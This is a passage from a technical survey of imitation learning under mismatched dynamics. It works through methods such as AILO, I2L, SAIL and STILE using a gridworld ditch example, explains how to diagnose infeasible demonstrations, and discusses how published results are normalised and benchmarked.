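AILO's advisor has the simpler problem that it never looks beyond the next state. At the edge, (1,0), the expert's next state is (2,0). Staying at the edge leaves the learner one cell away from (2,0), while moving up to (1,1) leaves it two cells away by city-block distance. The advisor therefore recommends staying, since it can't take into account that moving up is the first step of a detour to the goal.

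The learner's objective then reinforces this advice. AILO's target gives a one-third share each to moving right at (0,0), staying at (1,0) and some action at (2,0). The Jensen-Shannon divergence from this target is 0.195 for the waiting policy and 0.548 for the detour. Under GAIfO, both policies had a divergence of 0.548, so the advisor makes the learner more likely to wait in this example.

On the diagonal grid, the reachable state nearest to the expert's next state lies on the way to the goal, but at the ditch the learner has to move away from the expert's path before it can rejoin it. I2L and AILO restore a usable training signal in both cases, but they still judge a state by how closely it resembles the expert's, regardless of where it leads. They are therefore better suited to a robot whose legs differ slightly from the expert's than to one whose route is blocked.

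### Removing unreachable states from the target

In *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Xue, Feng and colleagues (2025) criticise the premise, which they attribute to Gangwani and Peng among others, that good policies visit similar states under different dynamics. They give the example of a car that can safely drive fast in light traffic but would crash in heavy traffic. If the state includes speed, a good driver visits different states in the two situations, and copying the fast driver in heavy traffic would be dangerous.

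ASOR imitates only states that some policy can reach under every set of dynamics considered. These states are not known in advance, so ASOR selects states that policies visit often and that have a high estimated value. A discriminator learns to recognise the selected states, and its output becomes a bonus added to the task reward.

Adding ASOR to an existing method raised the average score from 0.36 to 0.45 on 12 data sets from simulated robots with different masses and surroundings. In separate experiments, the gain was small for HalfCheetah. Xue and colleagues explain that this robot cannot fall over, so a change in dynamics has little effect on which states it can reach. They sometimes cite Gangwani and Peng for one of their baselines, SOIL, but it is a different method, so these experiments do not test I2L.

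In the ditch example, removing the unreachable state (2,0) would not be enough to make the learner prefer the detour. The target would then consist of (0,0), (1,0) and (3,0) in equal shares. The Wasserstein distance would stay at 0.875 for waiting and rise to 1.42 for the detour. The detour still spends most of its time away from the expert's cells, so the learner would need ASOR's task reward to prefer it.

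### What theory promises about the closest policy

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove a guarantee for a learner that cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour. Their algorithm STILE compares every pair of available policies and selects one whose state-action distribution is close to the expert's. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the learner's total discounted reward falls short of the expert's by at most

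3δ / (1 − γ),

plus an error that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. Here δ is the smallest total absolute difference between the expert's distribution and that of any policy available to the learner.

The shortfall cannot exceed 1 / (1 − γ), the largest possible total reward, so the guarantee is uninformative once δ reaches 1/3. Closeness to the expert therefore guarantees a good result only when the learner can nearly match the expert. In the ditch example, the expert spends a quarter of its time in the unreachable cell, and the learner has to spend that time elsewhere, which makes δ at least 0.5.

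STILE is also impractical for neural networks, because there are far too many pairs of policies to compare. For practical use, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues instead propose changing where the learner's practice runs start. Starting them from the expert's states is a common way to speed up imitation, but practice is wasted in states that the learner cannot reach on its own. They recommend also starting from states recorded from a policy that the learner could run, even a mediocre one. The best data for this cover the states that the learner's best policy visits.

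In one of their tests, which resembles the ditch, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. Across their experiments, starting from states the learner could reach worked better than starting from the expert's states.

In the ditch example, an old recording of a clumsy robot on the detour would let the learner practise from (3,1), one step from the goal. It would then find the goal without discovering the whole detour by chance. But this method still computes the reward by comparing the learner's states with the expert's, so the learner could reach the goal while practising and still earn more by waiting at the edge.

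## Following the expert state by state with an inverse dynamics model

Another family of methods keeps the expert's own states as targets and works one step at a time, whereas I2L and AILO change the whole distribution that the learner has to match. In each state, a predictor estimates which state the expert would have entered next, and the learner's inverse dynamics model outputs an action to reach it. These methods don't use the expert's actions, so the expert and learner can have different masses, motors or even bodies, provided that the learner can reach the next state or get close to it.

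### Behavioural cloning from observation

*Behavioral Cloning from Observation* presents the simplest method of this kind, which FABCO builds on. The learner first moves at random and records its states and actions. From this record, the inverse model learns to maximize the probability of the action the learner took between each pair of consecutive states. It then labels every demonstrated step with the most probable action, and a policy learns to reproduce these labels. The learner can also run the new policy, add the resulting data to its record and repeat the process.

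Because the random movements come before the demonstrations, the learner can pick up a new task quickly. In simulated tests, GAIL needed at least 40 times as many steps in the environment to perform as well. But the expert and learner had the same body in these tests, so the results don't show how well the method works when their dynamics differ. As in ordinary behavioral cloning, small errors also take the learner into states that no demonstration covers, where its errors grow.

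### How SAIL chooses an action

SAIL (state alignment-based imitation learning) tries to bring the learner back when it drifts. Liu and colleagues first train an inverse model g(s, s′) on the learner's random movements and a next-state predictor f(s) on the demonstrations.

The predictor is a variational autoencoder. It compresses a state into a short code z with some random noise, then computes a prediction from that code. Training maximises

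E[log p(s′ | z)] − β KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z | s) is the distribution of codes for state s and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second limits how much the code reveals about the state. With a larger β, the codes of neighbouring states overlap more, so the predictor gives nearly the same next state for all of them.

Together the two networks suggest the action g(s, f(s)). SAIL turns this suggestion into a prior, a distribution that favours similar actions:

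p_prior(a | s) ∝ exp(−‖(g(s, f(s)) − a) / σ‖²).

Liu and colleagues set σ to 0.1. For a robot with one motor, a command 0.1 away from the suggestion then has 37% of the suggestion's probability density, and one 0.3 away has about 0.01%.

The prior gives poor advice once the learner is far from every demonstration. SAIL therefore adds a reward from a Wasserstein critic φ, of the kind described in the second section. In a run of T steps, a step from s to s′ earns

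r(s, s′) = [φ(s′) − average of φ over the expert's states] / T.

If the critic is optimal, these rewards add up to minus the Wasserstein distance between the learner's states and the expert's. The learner then maximises

J = L_CLIP − λ KL(π(· | s) ‖ p_prior(· | s)).

L_CLIP is the objective of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. L_CLIP uses the reward above, and λ sets the strength of the prior. The policy is first trained to imitate the prior, so it does not start this stage with random behaviour.

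The prior is necessary because the critic's reward depends only on the state the learner enters. Suppose the expert hops back and forth between two states. If each state has a fixed value, hopping can't be better than staying put in either state, since state 2 would have to be worth both more and less than state 1. Liu and colleagues use a similar argument to show that AIRL with a state-based reward can't learn to hop. SAIL's reward has the same limitation, but the learner gets the next state from SAIL's prior.

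In tests on HalfCheetah and Humanoid with 20 demonstrations, combining the reward and the prior worked best. The reward alone did worst, and the prior alone gradually failed on Humanoid as the learner strayed too far for the autoencoder to help.

### Why predicting states corrects drift

In a simple example, an expert moves right along a straight line, one unit per step. The learner has drifted to (3, 0.2), and the nearest demonstrated state is (3, 0). A smooth network that predicts actions outputs a move of about (1, 0) for both positions. The learner therefore lands at about (4, 0.2), about as far from the line as before.

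A smooth network that predicts states also gives almost the same output for both positions, but the output is a state, (4, 0). The inverse model takes the learner's actual position as input and returns a move of (1, −0.2), which brings the learner back to the line. This correction depends on an accurate inverse model.

Liu and colleagues tested the argument by training the same type of autoencoder to predict actions. The table compares results on HalfCheetah with 50 demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning. The expert and learner had the same dynamics.

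| Predictor | Predicting states | Predicting actions |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, β = 0.1 | 7,102 | 231 |
| Autoencoder, β = 0.01 | 5,893 | 1,320 |
| Ordinary network | 4,760 | 4,813 |

With ordinary networks, the two approaches score about the same. Smoothing raises the score when the network predicts states and greatly lowers it when the network predicts actions, which is consistent with the example.

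### Results on robots with altered bodies

For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues recorded demonstrations from the standard Ant and Swimmer and changed the learner's body. HeavyAnt was twice as dense as the standard Ant, LightAnt was a tenth as dense, and DisabledAnt had front legs three quarters as long. The modified swimmers had 2.5 times the standard density, a twentieth of it, or segments of different lengths. Cloning in this table means copying the expert's recorded actions.

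| Learner | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeavyAnt | 551 | −1,089 | −62 | 5,608 |
| LightAnt | 4,937 | −972 | −626 | 4,335 |
| DisabledAnt | 1,042 | −1,034 | −3,253 | 3,306 |
| HeavySwimmer | 256 | 255 | 301 | 286 |
| LightSwimmer | 278 | −4 | 68 | 343 |
| DisabledSwimmer | 249 | 228 | 283 | 288 |

Liu and colleagues write that SAIL leads in all six environments, but in their results cloning did best on LightAnt and AIRL did best on HeavySwimmer. SAIL's advantage is largest on HeavyAnt and DisabledAnt, where copying the expert's actions led the learner into dangerous states. On the other four robots, cloning made the learner move less efficiently but did not make it fail. Cloning takes little compute, so it is worth trying first if the demonstrations include actions and the two agents share an action space.

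GAIL's scores on the modified ants are weak evidence of how well it handles different dynamics, because it also failed on the unmodified Ant. With 50 demonstrations on the unmodified Ant, GAIL scored 284 and AIRL scored −394, compared with about 6,200 for the expert. Those tests allowed fewer than a million steps in the environment, which may have been too few for GAIL.

Cloning is a better baseline because it scored 5,853 on the unmodified Ant, close to SAIL's 5,989. On HeavyAnt, cloning lost about 90% of its score, while SAIL lost 6%, falling to 5,608.

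### The choice of β

Much of SAIL's success on HeavyAnt depends on one setting. The next table shows the learner's score after training to imitate the prior and again after reinforcement learning.

| β | HeavyAnt, initial | HeavyAnt, final |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 259 | 282 |
| 0.15 | 1,150 | 1,503 |
| 0.1 | 1,219 | 5,208 |
| 0.05 | 988 | 4,851 |
| 0.01 | 741 | 1,921 |
| 0.005 | 321 | 399 |
| Ordinary network | 359 | −62 |

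Without the autoencoder, reinforcement learning made the learner worse. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low β to overfitting, because a predictor that fits the demonstrations too closely is of little use to a learner that moves differently. If β is too high, the predictions become too blurred to follow.

The paper recommends setting β between 0.01 and 0.1, but on HeavyAnt the lower end of that range gave only 37% of the best score. Its claim that the autoencoder beat the ordinary network in every setting is true only if β is well chosen. On HalfCheetah with 50 demonstrations, the ordinary network beat the autoencoder when β was 0.2, 0.15 or 0.005.

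Liu and colleagues could compare settings of β by their true returns, but an engineer who uses imitation because no reward function exists has to find another way to choose it.

### An ant that followed a point

The inverse model also lets the learner have a different body from the expert, as long as the two share part of their state. In one experiment, a point mass demonstrated how to get through a U-shaped maze, and a four-legged ant had to follow it. The ant's state has 30 dimensions, but only its two position coordinates have a counterpart in the point mass's state.

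Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on the point's positions. The autoencoder predicted the next position, and the ant's inverse model turned that position and the ant's full state into motor commands. After a million training steps, the ant reached the other side of the maze in 80% of attempts.

The maze had the same layout for both agents, so the ant could follow the point's route. This experiment therefore tests whether the learner can find its own way of moving along a usable route, but not what happens when the route is out of reach.

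### Two states that no action connects

By Bayes' rule, a correct inverse model gives each action the probability

P(a | s, s′) = p(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b p(s′ | s, b) π(b | s),

where π is the policy that collected the training data, p is the learner's dynamics and the sum runs over all actions b. If no action leads from s to s′, every term is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. There is no correct probability to learn.

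Cao and colleagues note that a perfect inverse model would output "Infeasible" for a pair of states that the learner cannot step between. A standard network has no such output, because its probabilities over discrete actions always add up to 1, and with continuous actions it always returns a command for each motor. The learner never made the impossible step, so no training example covers it, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates from other pairs.

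At the edge of the ditch, the expert's next state is (2,0), one cell to the right. In open cells, the learner always makes that move with the action "right", so the network will probably predict "right" at the edge too. It may do so confidently, for example with a probability of 0.96 for "right" and 0.01 for each of the learner's other four actions. A confident output is therefore not evidence that the learner can make the step. A separate forward model can reveal the problem if it has data from the edge. Takahashi and colleagues use such a model to score demonstrated steps.

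A learner trained by behavioural cloning from observation copies the label and walks into the edge for the rest of the episode. Collecting more data with this policy doesn't help. The new examples show that "right" at the edge leaves the learner at (1,0), but none of them includes a step to (2,0), so "right" is still the most natural extrapolation for that step.

SAIL gets stuck in the same place. With the probabilities above, a policy that always moves right at the edge has a KL penalty of 0.04λ, and one that always moves up, towards the detour, has a penalty of 4.6λ. The drift correction also works against the detour. If the learner gets to (1,1) anyway, the autoencoder will probably treat it as having drifted from (1,0) and predict (2,0) again. Moving right from (1,1) runs into the ditch and moving down returns to the edge, so neither makes progress. The Wasserstein reward doesn't help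 either, because waiting has a smaller distance from the expert than the detour does.

The same extrapolation can be useful when the target is only slightly out of the learner's reach. On the grid where only the expert moves diagonally, the learner can't step from (0,0) to (1,1), but the inverse model will probably output "right" or "up", either of which brings the learner closer. From the next cell, the autoencoder again predicts a state on the diagonal, so the learner can zigzag to the goal. If a demonstrated step is slightly too long for a robot arm, the model may return the arm's fastest movement in the correct direction.

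If a task reward is available, it can eventually override bad advice. In *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2020), the inverse model and the policy train together, and the update for the policy is

g + λ₀ λ₁ᵏ Σ ∇ log π(a′ | s),

where g is the usual update from the task reward, a′ is the inferred action and k grows with the number of training iterations. Because λ₁ is below 1, the demonstrations' influence fades. If λ₁ is 0.95, it falls to 0.6% of its initial strength by k = 100. At the ditch, the learner would then be free to learn the detour, but it would have to find it by exploring. SAIL has no task reward to take over in this way.

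### When SAIL did worse than GAIL

Cao and colleagues included SAIL in the experiments on their tracking score, where most of the demonstrations came from dissimilar experts.

| Task | From dissimilar experts | GAIL | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1,000 of 1,100 | 31 ± 24 | −3 ± 28 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 of 1,100 | 261 ± 6 | 19 ± 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 of 1,050 | 2,444 ± 441 | −603 ± 390 |
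| Hopper | 1,000 of 1,100 | 3,010 ± 362 | −7 ± 11 |

Cao and colleagues' explanation is that SAIL follows the demonstrated states more strictly than GAIL does, including those far from feasible.

The ditch example with nine jumps and one detour shows how strictly following the expert's states can hurt the learner. At the edge, nine demonstrations continue to (2,0) and one to (1,1). A predictor that averages them outputs (1.9, 0.1), and the inverse model again returns "right". GAIfO compares whole distributions instead of predicting one next state for each situation. On these demonstrations, the detour has a lower Jensen-Shannon divergence than waiting, so GAIfO can favour the one feasible demonstration even though the other nine outnumber it. SAIL's Wasserstein reward would also slightly favour the detour, with a distance of 1.02 against 1.06 for waiting, but its prior still directs the learner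 towards the ditch.

This result is compatible with SAIL's success on HeavyAnt. Liu and colleagues took all their demonstrations from the standard version of each robot, and SAIL's high scores suggest that the altered robots could follow most of them at least roughly. Following demonstrations strictly helps when their states are good targets, but in Cao and colleagues' data, at least 90% of the demonstrations came from dissimilar experts, so many of the targets were bad.

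The two studies also used GAIL differently. Liu and colleagues gave it the expert's actions, which can mislead a learner with a different body. Cao and colleagues removed the actions from the demonstrations, and their imitation runs took about 70 million steps to converge. These differences made GAIL a much stronger baseline in the second study.

Infeasible demonstrations may not explain all of SAIL's failure there. A Hopper can score around 1,000 with a constant reward, so a score of −7 means training broke down almost completely. The data also mixed four experts who may have moved differently from the same state, and averaging two feasible gaits can produce a next state that belongs to neither. A badly chosen β could have done similar damage. Training SAIL only on demonstrations from similar experts would help separate these causes.

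Strictly following the expert's states can work well once the infeasible demonstrations are given little weight. The model that succeeded in Cao and colleagues' bookshelf task was a variational autoencoder that predicted the next state. Their method was close to SAIL without the Wasserstein reward, except that it used a geometric calculation instead of an inverse model.

The same combination solves the ditch example. Weighting each jump by 0.011 and the detour by 1 moves the average next state at the edge from (1.9, 0.1) to about (1.09, 0.91), so the inverse model returns "up" and the learner starts the detour.

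### State predictors in recent robot learning

Splitting a policy into a state predictor and an inverse model has since become common, mostly because it makes better use of data. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the predictor learns from plentiful recordings without actions, such as videos, and the inverse model needs only a limited amount of data with actions. An engineer can also keep the predictor for a second robot and retrain only the inverse model, as long as the second robot can make the same transitions.

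Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, explain why the split can help even if expert and learner have the same dynamics. The variance of the expert's action a in state s has two parts:

Var(a | s) = E[Var(a | s, s′)] + Var(E[a | s, s′]).

Knowing the next state removes the second part. Suppose an expert at a junction turns left (−1) half the time and right (+1) the other half. The variance of the action is 1 if only the current state is known, and zero if the next state is known too. However, the predictor's errors pass into the action. Schäfer and colleagues describe this as added bias, and in the conference version of their paper they note that prediction also introduces its own variance.

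In four navigation tasks, cloning needed on average three times as many human demonstrations as the split policy to perform equally well, and up to five times as many. In a three-dimensional video game, the split policy reached 87% of the milestones with 15 demonstrations, while cloning reached 81% with 25.

They observed that where the human players' actions varied little, the inverse model returned nearly the same action whichever next state it received, because it had learned from demonstrations in which the current state was enough to predict the action. Such a model could not steer a learner with different dynamics back when it drifted. The data for an inverse model should therefore include varied actions from similar states, which SAIL's random movements provide.

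Impossible steps are a practical concern again because engineers now use video generators to predict states. A generated video can show an object jumping from one place to another, which no robot can reproduce. Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026), in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, tested how well an inverse model follows such videos. The table shows success rates for pushing a T-shaped block into position within a plan of 25 steps, over 50 attempts per entry.

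| Source of the planned states | Inverse model | Projection onto feasible states |
|---|---|---|
| General video generator | 0% | 56% |
| Generator adapted with 100 demonstrations | 10% | 80% |
| Expert | 52% | 98% |

The inverse model failed on nearly half of the expert's plans, so impossible plans do not explain all of its failures. But it almost never succeeded with the generator's plans. In separate real-world manipulation tests, *TC-IDM* (2026) also found large differences between inverse models. One drifted over time and failed almost every hard task, while a more stable one completed some of them.

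The method in the last column of the table allows the robot's plan to depart from the video. It uses a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Starting from the states in the video, the method adjusts states and actions together to minimise the difference from the video, the distance between the last state and the goal, and the size of the actions. As it does so, it increasingly penalises any step that disagrees with the world model. The robot carries out the first few actions and then plans again.

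The projection method repairs many bad plans, but following a bad video plan can still work less well than planning without a video. A planner that used the same world model but no video succeeded in 74% of attempts, while the projection method succeeded in 56% with the general video generator. For plans of 80 steps, the projection method succeeded in only 4% of attempts with that generator and 36% with the expert's states.

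In the ditch example, the goal cost would favor leaving the edge. If the world model predicts the ditch correctly and the plan covers at least seven steps, a plan that takes the detour satisfies the dynamics and ends at the goal, while one that keeps pressing right ends two cells short. The method may still miss the detour, because it improves the plan through small changes and the detour's first step leads away from the states in the video.

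## Choosing a remedy and testing whether it worked

A remedy that suits one kind of mismatch can make another worse. SAIL's correction for drift, for instance, helped a heavier robot but would push the learner in the ditch example back to the edge. Before choosing a method, an engineer should therefore find out which steps the learner cannot make.

### Finding out what is infeasible

In a simulator, the engineer can train a policy to track the demonstrations, as Cao and colleagues do to calculate their weights, and plot its distance from the expert at every step. If the distance stays near zero in some demonstrations but not others, only some are infeasible. If it rises suddenly at the same point in all of them, they probably share an infeasible step. For the jump in the ditch example, the distances are 0, 1 and 2, so the learner first departs from the expert at the second step. If a small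 error appears at the start and persists throughout, the learner probably misses every step slightly.

Large distances can also have other causes. A learner that moves more slowly than the expert falls behind even on a route it can follow. One check is to measure how close the learner ever comes to each demonstrated state, regardless of when it gets there. On the grid where only the expert moves diagonally, that distance is zero for all five cells. The tracking policy may also have failed to learn. A recording of the learner's own movements at a similar speed is a good control, because every step in it is feasible. If the policy can't track that recording either, its failures on the expert's demonstrations are weak evidence of infeasibility.

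After finding a point where the learner cannot follow the demonstration, the engineer can reward it for reaching later demonstrated states by any route. If the learner reaches one, it can rejoin the demonstration there. An engineer without a simulator can catch some infeasible steps by comparing each demonstrated step with the robot's joint, speed and workspace limits.

### Matching the remedy to the situation

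| What is infeasible | What is available | Remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some demonstrations | Simulator | Weight demonstrations by tracking score | The learner's attempts show which ones it can follow |
| Some demonstrations, and others are poor | Simulator and each demonstration's return | Multiply feasibility by an optimality score | A feasible demonstration may not be worth copying |
| Short stretches | Random movements of the real robot | FABCO | It drops the bad steps and keeps the rest |
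| Short stretches | Practice, but no dynamics model | EF-GAIfO | The learner's experience provides the score |
| A step in every demonstration | Task reward | k-step repair or HA-DIIQN | The reward makes a way around worth finding |
| A step in every demonstration | Practice, but no task reward | SILO | The learner can skip the step and aim for a later state |
| A step in every demonstration | An expert who can record again | Live feedback on feasibility | The expert can replace the step |
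| Every step, by a little | Practice | GAIfO or VAIL with a gradient penalty, then AILO or I2L | A feasible substitute gives a more informative reward |
| Every step, by a little | Practice, and demonstrations that are nearly feasible | SAIL | The inverse model finds the learner's own action for each target |
| Every step, by a little | Human motions and a simulator | Adjust the motions, as ReActor does | The targets move to where the robot can track them |
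| Everything after one point | Any of these | New demonstrations or a task reward | The learner has no later state to rejoin |

EF-GAIfO is a poor choice when a route is blocked, because its score mainly measures what the robot's body can do. Takebayashi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave obstacles and terrain to future work.

A good demonstration recorded under the learner's own dynamics opens up another option. Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, combine as few as one such demonstration with imperfect recordings of the learner and plentiful data from other dynamics. Their method gives each recorded step the weight

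w = β w_other + (1 − β) w_own,

where the two terms estimate the step's value from the other dynamics and from the learner's own. The method sets β according to which estimate has had the smaller error, then trains a policy to copy the weighted actions. It needs no practice, which suits a robot that could damage itself, but it does need recorded actions.

### Combining remedies

Remedies that change the data should come before those that change the learning algorithm. The engineer first helps the expert record feasible motions, then filters or weights the remaining data, and only then trains a substitute, a state predictor or a policy that skips steps. The last stage can also use a task reward, if there is one.

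Researchers have tested several combinations in this order. Takahashi and colleagues combined feedback with step weights, Cao and colleagues combined weights with GAIfO and with a state predictor, and Xie and colleagues combined a filter with a tolerant tracking reward. Cao and colleagues note that their weights can be applied before any imitation algorithm, but that a learner cannot learn how to use a nearly feasible demonstration from the weights alone.

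There appear to be no published tests of feasibility weights with I2L, AILO or the full version of SAIL, or tests of step weights with a bridging method. Gangwani and colleagues suggested blending I2L with AILO but did not try it.

In the ditch example with nine jumps and one detour, the tracking weights from earlier should help I2L. They change the Wasserstein distance from the demonstrations from 1.06 to 1.83 for waiting, and from 1.02 to 0.06 for the detour. I2L's buffer would then strongly favour detours, but the learner would still have to produce one first.

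Weights and bridges can conflict, because a bridge leads to a later state in an infeasible demonstration, and a strict filter discards that whole demonstration. If the only feasible demonstrations are poor, the engineer should therefore try SILO on the unfiltered data as well.

### Warning signs during training

**Discriminator accuracy near 100%** is normal early in training. Interpreting it later requires measuring accuracy on demonstrations and learner runs that the discriminator has not trained on, in equal numbers. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that a discriminator can easily overfit, especially when it trains on old runs. If accuracy is high on the training data but much lower on new data, overfitting is the likely cause and a stronger gradient penalty may help. If it stays near 100% on new data, the learner may be unable to make the expert's transitions.

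The accuracy does not reveal whether the learner is making progress. An optimal discriminator is right with probability

1 − ½ Σ min(ρ_E, ρ_L),

where the sum runs over everything it can observe. In the original ditch example, this is 93% for state transitions and 81% for single states. Both figures are the same whether the learner waits at the edge or takes the detour to the goal.

To check whether the reward hardly varies, one can save some runs from a random policy, an early policy and the current one, and score them all with the current discriminator. If the average reward per step is about the same for all three, the learner has little to learn from. Plotting each episode's total reward against its length also helps. If the points lie on a straight line through zero, the total depends only on length.

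Rescoring old runs matters because the discriminator changes during training. In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024), the total learned reward on Hopper, Ant and Walker2d rose and then fell over three million steps, but the true return did not. The learned reward probably fell because the discriminator became stricter. The paper's alternative, a relative return, rose with the true return in every environment, so it may help an engineer choose between saved policies without a task reward.

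When episodes end early or stall, recording why each one ended and the last demonstrated state the learner reached helps narrow down the cause. Falling, exceeding a speed limit and running out of time call for different responses. If runs with different random seeds all stop before the same demonstrated step, it is worth testing whether that step is feasible for the learner. If they stop in different places, poor exploration or badly chosen settings are more likely causes.

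Divergence can fall without task success improving, and vice versa, so it is useful to plot the two together. Takebayashi and colleagues measured the Hausdorff distance between the learner's path and the feasible demonstrations, which is the largest gap between any point on one path and the nearest point on the other. In their five-path task, WGAIfO had a smaller average distance than GAIfO (1.74 versus 2.83) but reached the goal less often.

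### The best policy possible for the learner

Suppose a learner has a return of 3,000, the expert has 6,000, and the best policy possible under the learner's own dynamics has 3,200. The learner's return is 50% of the expert's and 94% of the best it could achieve. No algorithm can close 2,800 of the 3,000 points between the learner and the expert. Raising the learner's return to 3,100 would lift its share of the expert's return only to 52%, but it would halve the gap that training can close.

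The engineer still needs the comparison with the expert to decide whether the robot is good enough. If the job requires a return of 4,000, no remedy will get the robot there, and the engineer needs a different robot or an easier task.

Percentages also depend on what counts as zero. If zero is set at a random policy's return of 1,000, the two scores become 40% and 91%. In tasks that reward survival, the return of a learner trained with a constant reward is a stricter zero, because the learner can earn that much without imitating anyone.

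A scale that starts at zero return doesn't work when returns are negative. Suppose that in the ditch example each move subtracts one point and an episode lasts at most 20 moves. The expert's return is then −3, the detour's is −7, and that of a learner that never arrives is −20. If the scale starts at −20, the detour scores 13/17, or 76%, relative to the expert and 100% relative to the best policy possible for the learner.

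The best policy is unknown in practice, so researchers usually estimate it by training one with reinforcement learning on the true reward, under the learner's dynamics. Gangwani and colleagues report the returns of such a policy and of AILO, each as a share of the expert's return. The last column below is the ratio of the two.

| Robot | AILO / expert | True reward / expert | AILO / true reward |
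|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, more friction | 82% | 106% | 77% |
| Walker, heavy | 50% | 72% | 69% |
| Hopper, heavy | 67% | 65% | 103% |
| Ant, light | 2% | 75% | 3% |
| Humanoid, light | 26% | 32% | 81% |

AILO's average over all 15 combinations rises from 56% to 71% with this baseline. Light Ant and light Humanoid have similarly low scores as fractions of the expert's return, but only Ant's is clearly a failure of imitation.

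The 103% for Hopper shows that this baseline is not a true maximum. On light Humanoid, I2L reached 45% of the expert's return, while the baseline policy, trained on the true reward, reached 32%. AILO's score there falls from 81% to 58% when measured against I2L's return instead of the baseline's. An engineer should therefore train the baseline for longer and with several random seeds, start some runs from the imitation policy, and use the highest return any policy achieves as the reference.

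This requires a reward, which the engineer may have hoped to avoid writing. A rough reward is often enough for testing, and the learner doesn't need access to it. If even a rough reward is impractical, a person can operate the robot directly to find out whether the task is possible.

Another useful control is to run the same method under the expert's own dynamics. In Gangwani and Peng's HalfCheetah experiments, GAIfO reached only 5,082 in this setting, compared with 7,500 for the expert, a shortfall that different dynamics cannot explain.

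### How published studies report their results

Returns are commonly scaled by the expert's return. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes a standard "performance" measure on which the expert scores 1, and *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) uses it with a random policy at 0. This is reasonable when the expert and the learner have the same dynamics, because the learner can in principle reach 1. The survey warns that such scales handle skewed data badly. An average of 0.5 could mean that every run scored 0.5 or that half the runs scored 1 and the other half 0, so it helps to report each run.

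Studies in which the expert and learner have different dynamics report their results in different ways. Gangwani and colleagues divide the learner's return by the expert's. Gangwani and Peng, like Cao and colleagues, give raw returns for their simulated walking robots, and Takebayashi and colleagues give success rates. The next table compares the simulated experiments behind four of the remedies.

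| Method | What differs for the learner | Demonstrations | Training runs | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2L | Half gravity, double density or triple joint friction | One, with 1,000 states | 8 | Return |
| AILO | Half gravity, double mass or double joint friction | 50 transitions (1,000 for Humanoid) | 6 | Share of expert's return |
| Tracking score | Joint limits, foot friction, leg force or gravity | 1,020 to 1,100, from four experts | 5 | Return |
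| EF-GAIfO, point mass | Speed limits | 20 or 50 | 20 | Success rate |

Scores from different rows are not comparable, even for the same robot. On Walker2d with half gravity, I2L had similar returns in the 2020 study (3,547) and the 2022 study (about 3,670). The expert's return was 6,200 in the first study but only 4,829 in the second, so I2L's share of the expert's return rose from 57% to 76%.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) trained learners with many combinations of settings and scored them on a scale where the expert scores 1. On Ant, the 90th percentile score was 0.18 and the 99th was 0.92. On HalfCheetah, the figures were 0.80 and 1.10. A new method can therefore beat an older one just because its developers tuned it more carefully.

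Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, particularly if the methods share their code. Gangwani and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same type of reward network for AILO, GAIfO and VAIL. The mixture of demonstrations can still decide the outcome. Cao and colleagues chose a mixture on which plain imitation would fail, so their results are good evidence that weighting can help but poor evidence of how often an engineer will need it.

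### A shared benchmark with unreachable states

Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ODRL* that researchers cannot show which method is best if they each build their own test environments. Their benchmark for reinforcement learning under changed dynamics has 122 tasks: 80 with walking robots, 18 in mazes and 24 with a robot hand. The learner gets a lot of data from the original dynamics and a little from the changed ones. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, and the benchmark supplies the returns of both for every task.

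ODRL includes unreachable states but does not label them. In the hardest version of one Ant task, each hip can turn only between −6 and 6 degrees, instead of −30 and 30. The robot's state includes its joint angles, so a state with a hip at 20 degrees is out of reach. In the maze tasks, the start and goal stay in place but the wall layout changes, which can block a route that used to be open.

No method did best on every kind of change, and none had meaningful success in the mazes. Lyu and colleagues take the maze results as a sign that it is hard to adapt a policy to new barriers. But one of the mazes had no blocks inside it, and the learner earned a reward only at the goal, so poor exploration may explain much of the failure. Tighter joint limits were not always harder to handle. Almost all the methods they tested with recorded data from the changed dynamics did well on an Ant whose ankles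 had lost four-fifths of their range.

These results come from learners with a task reward, so they cannot be used to rank imitation methods. There still seems to be no shared imitation benchmark that identifies unreachable states.

ODRL's joint-limit tasks would be a good basis for testing these remedies. Researchers could record an expert with the full range of motion, remove the actions from the recording, and hide the task reward from the learner. The share of recorded states outside the learner's joint limits would be a lower bound on the share it can't reach. Varying the limits would show how much of the demonstration can be out of reach before each remedy fails.
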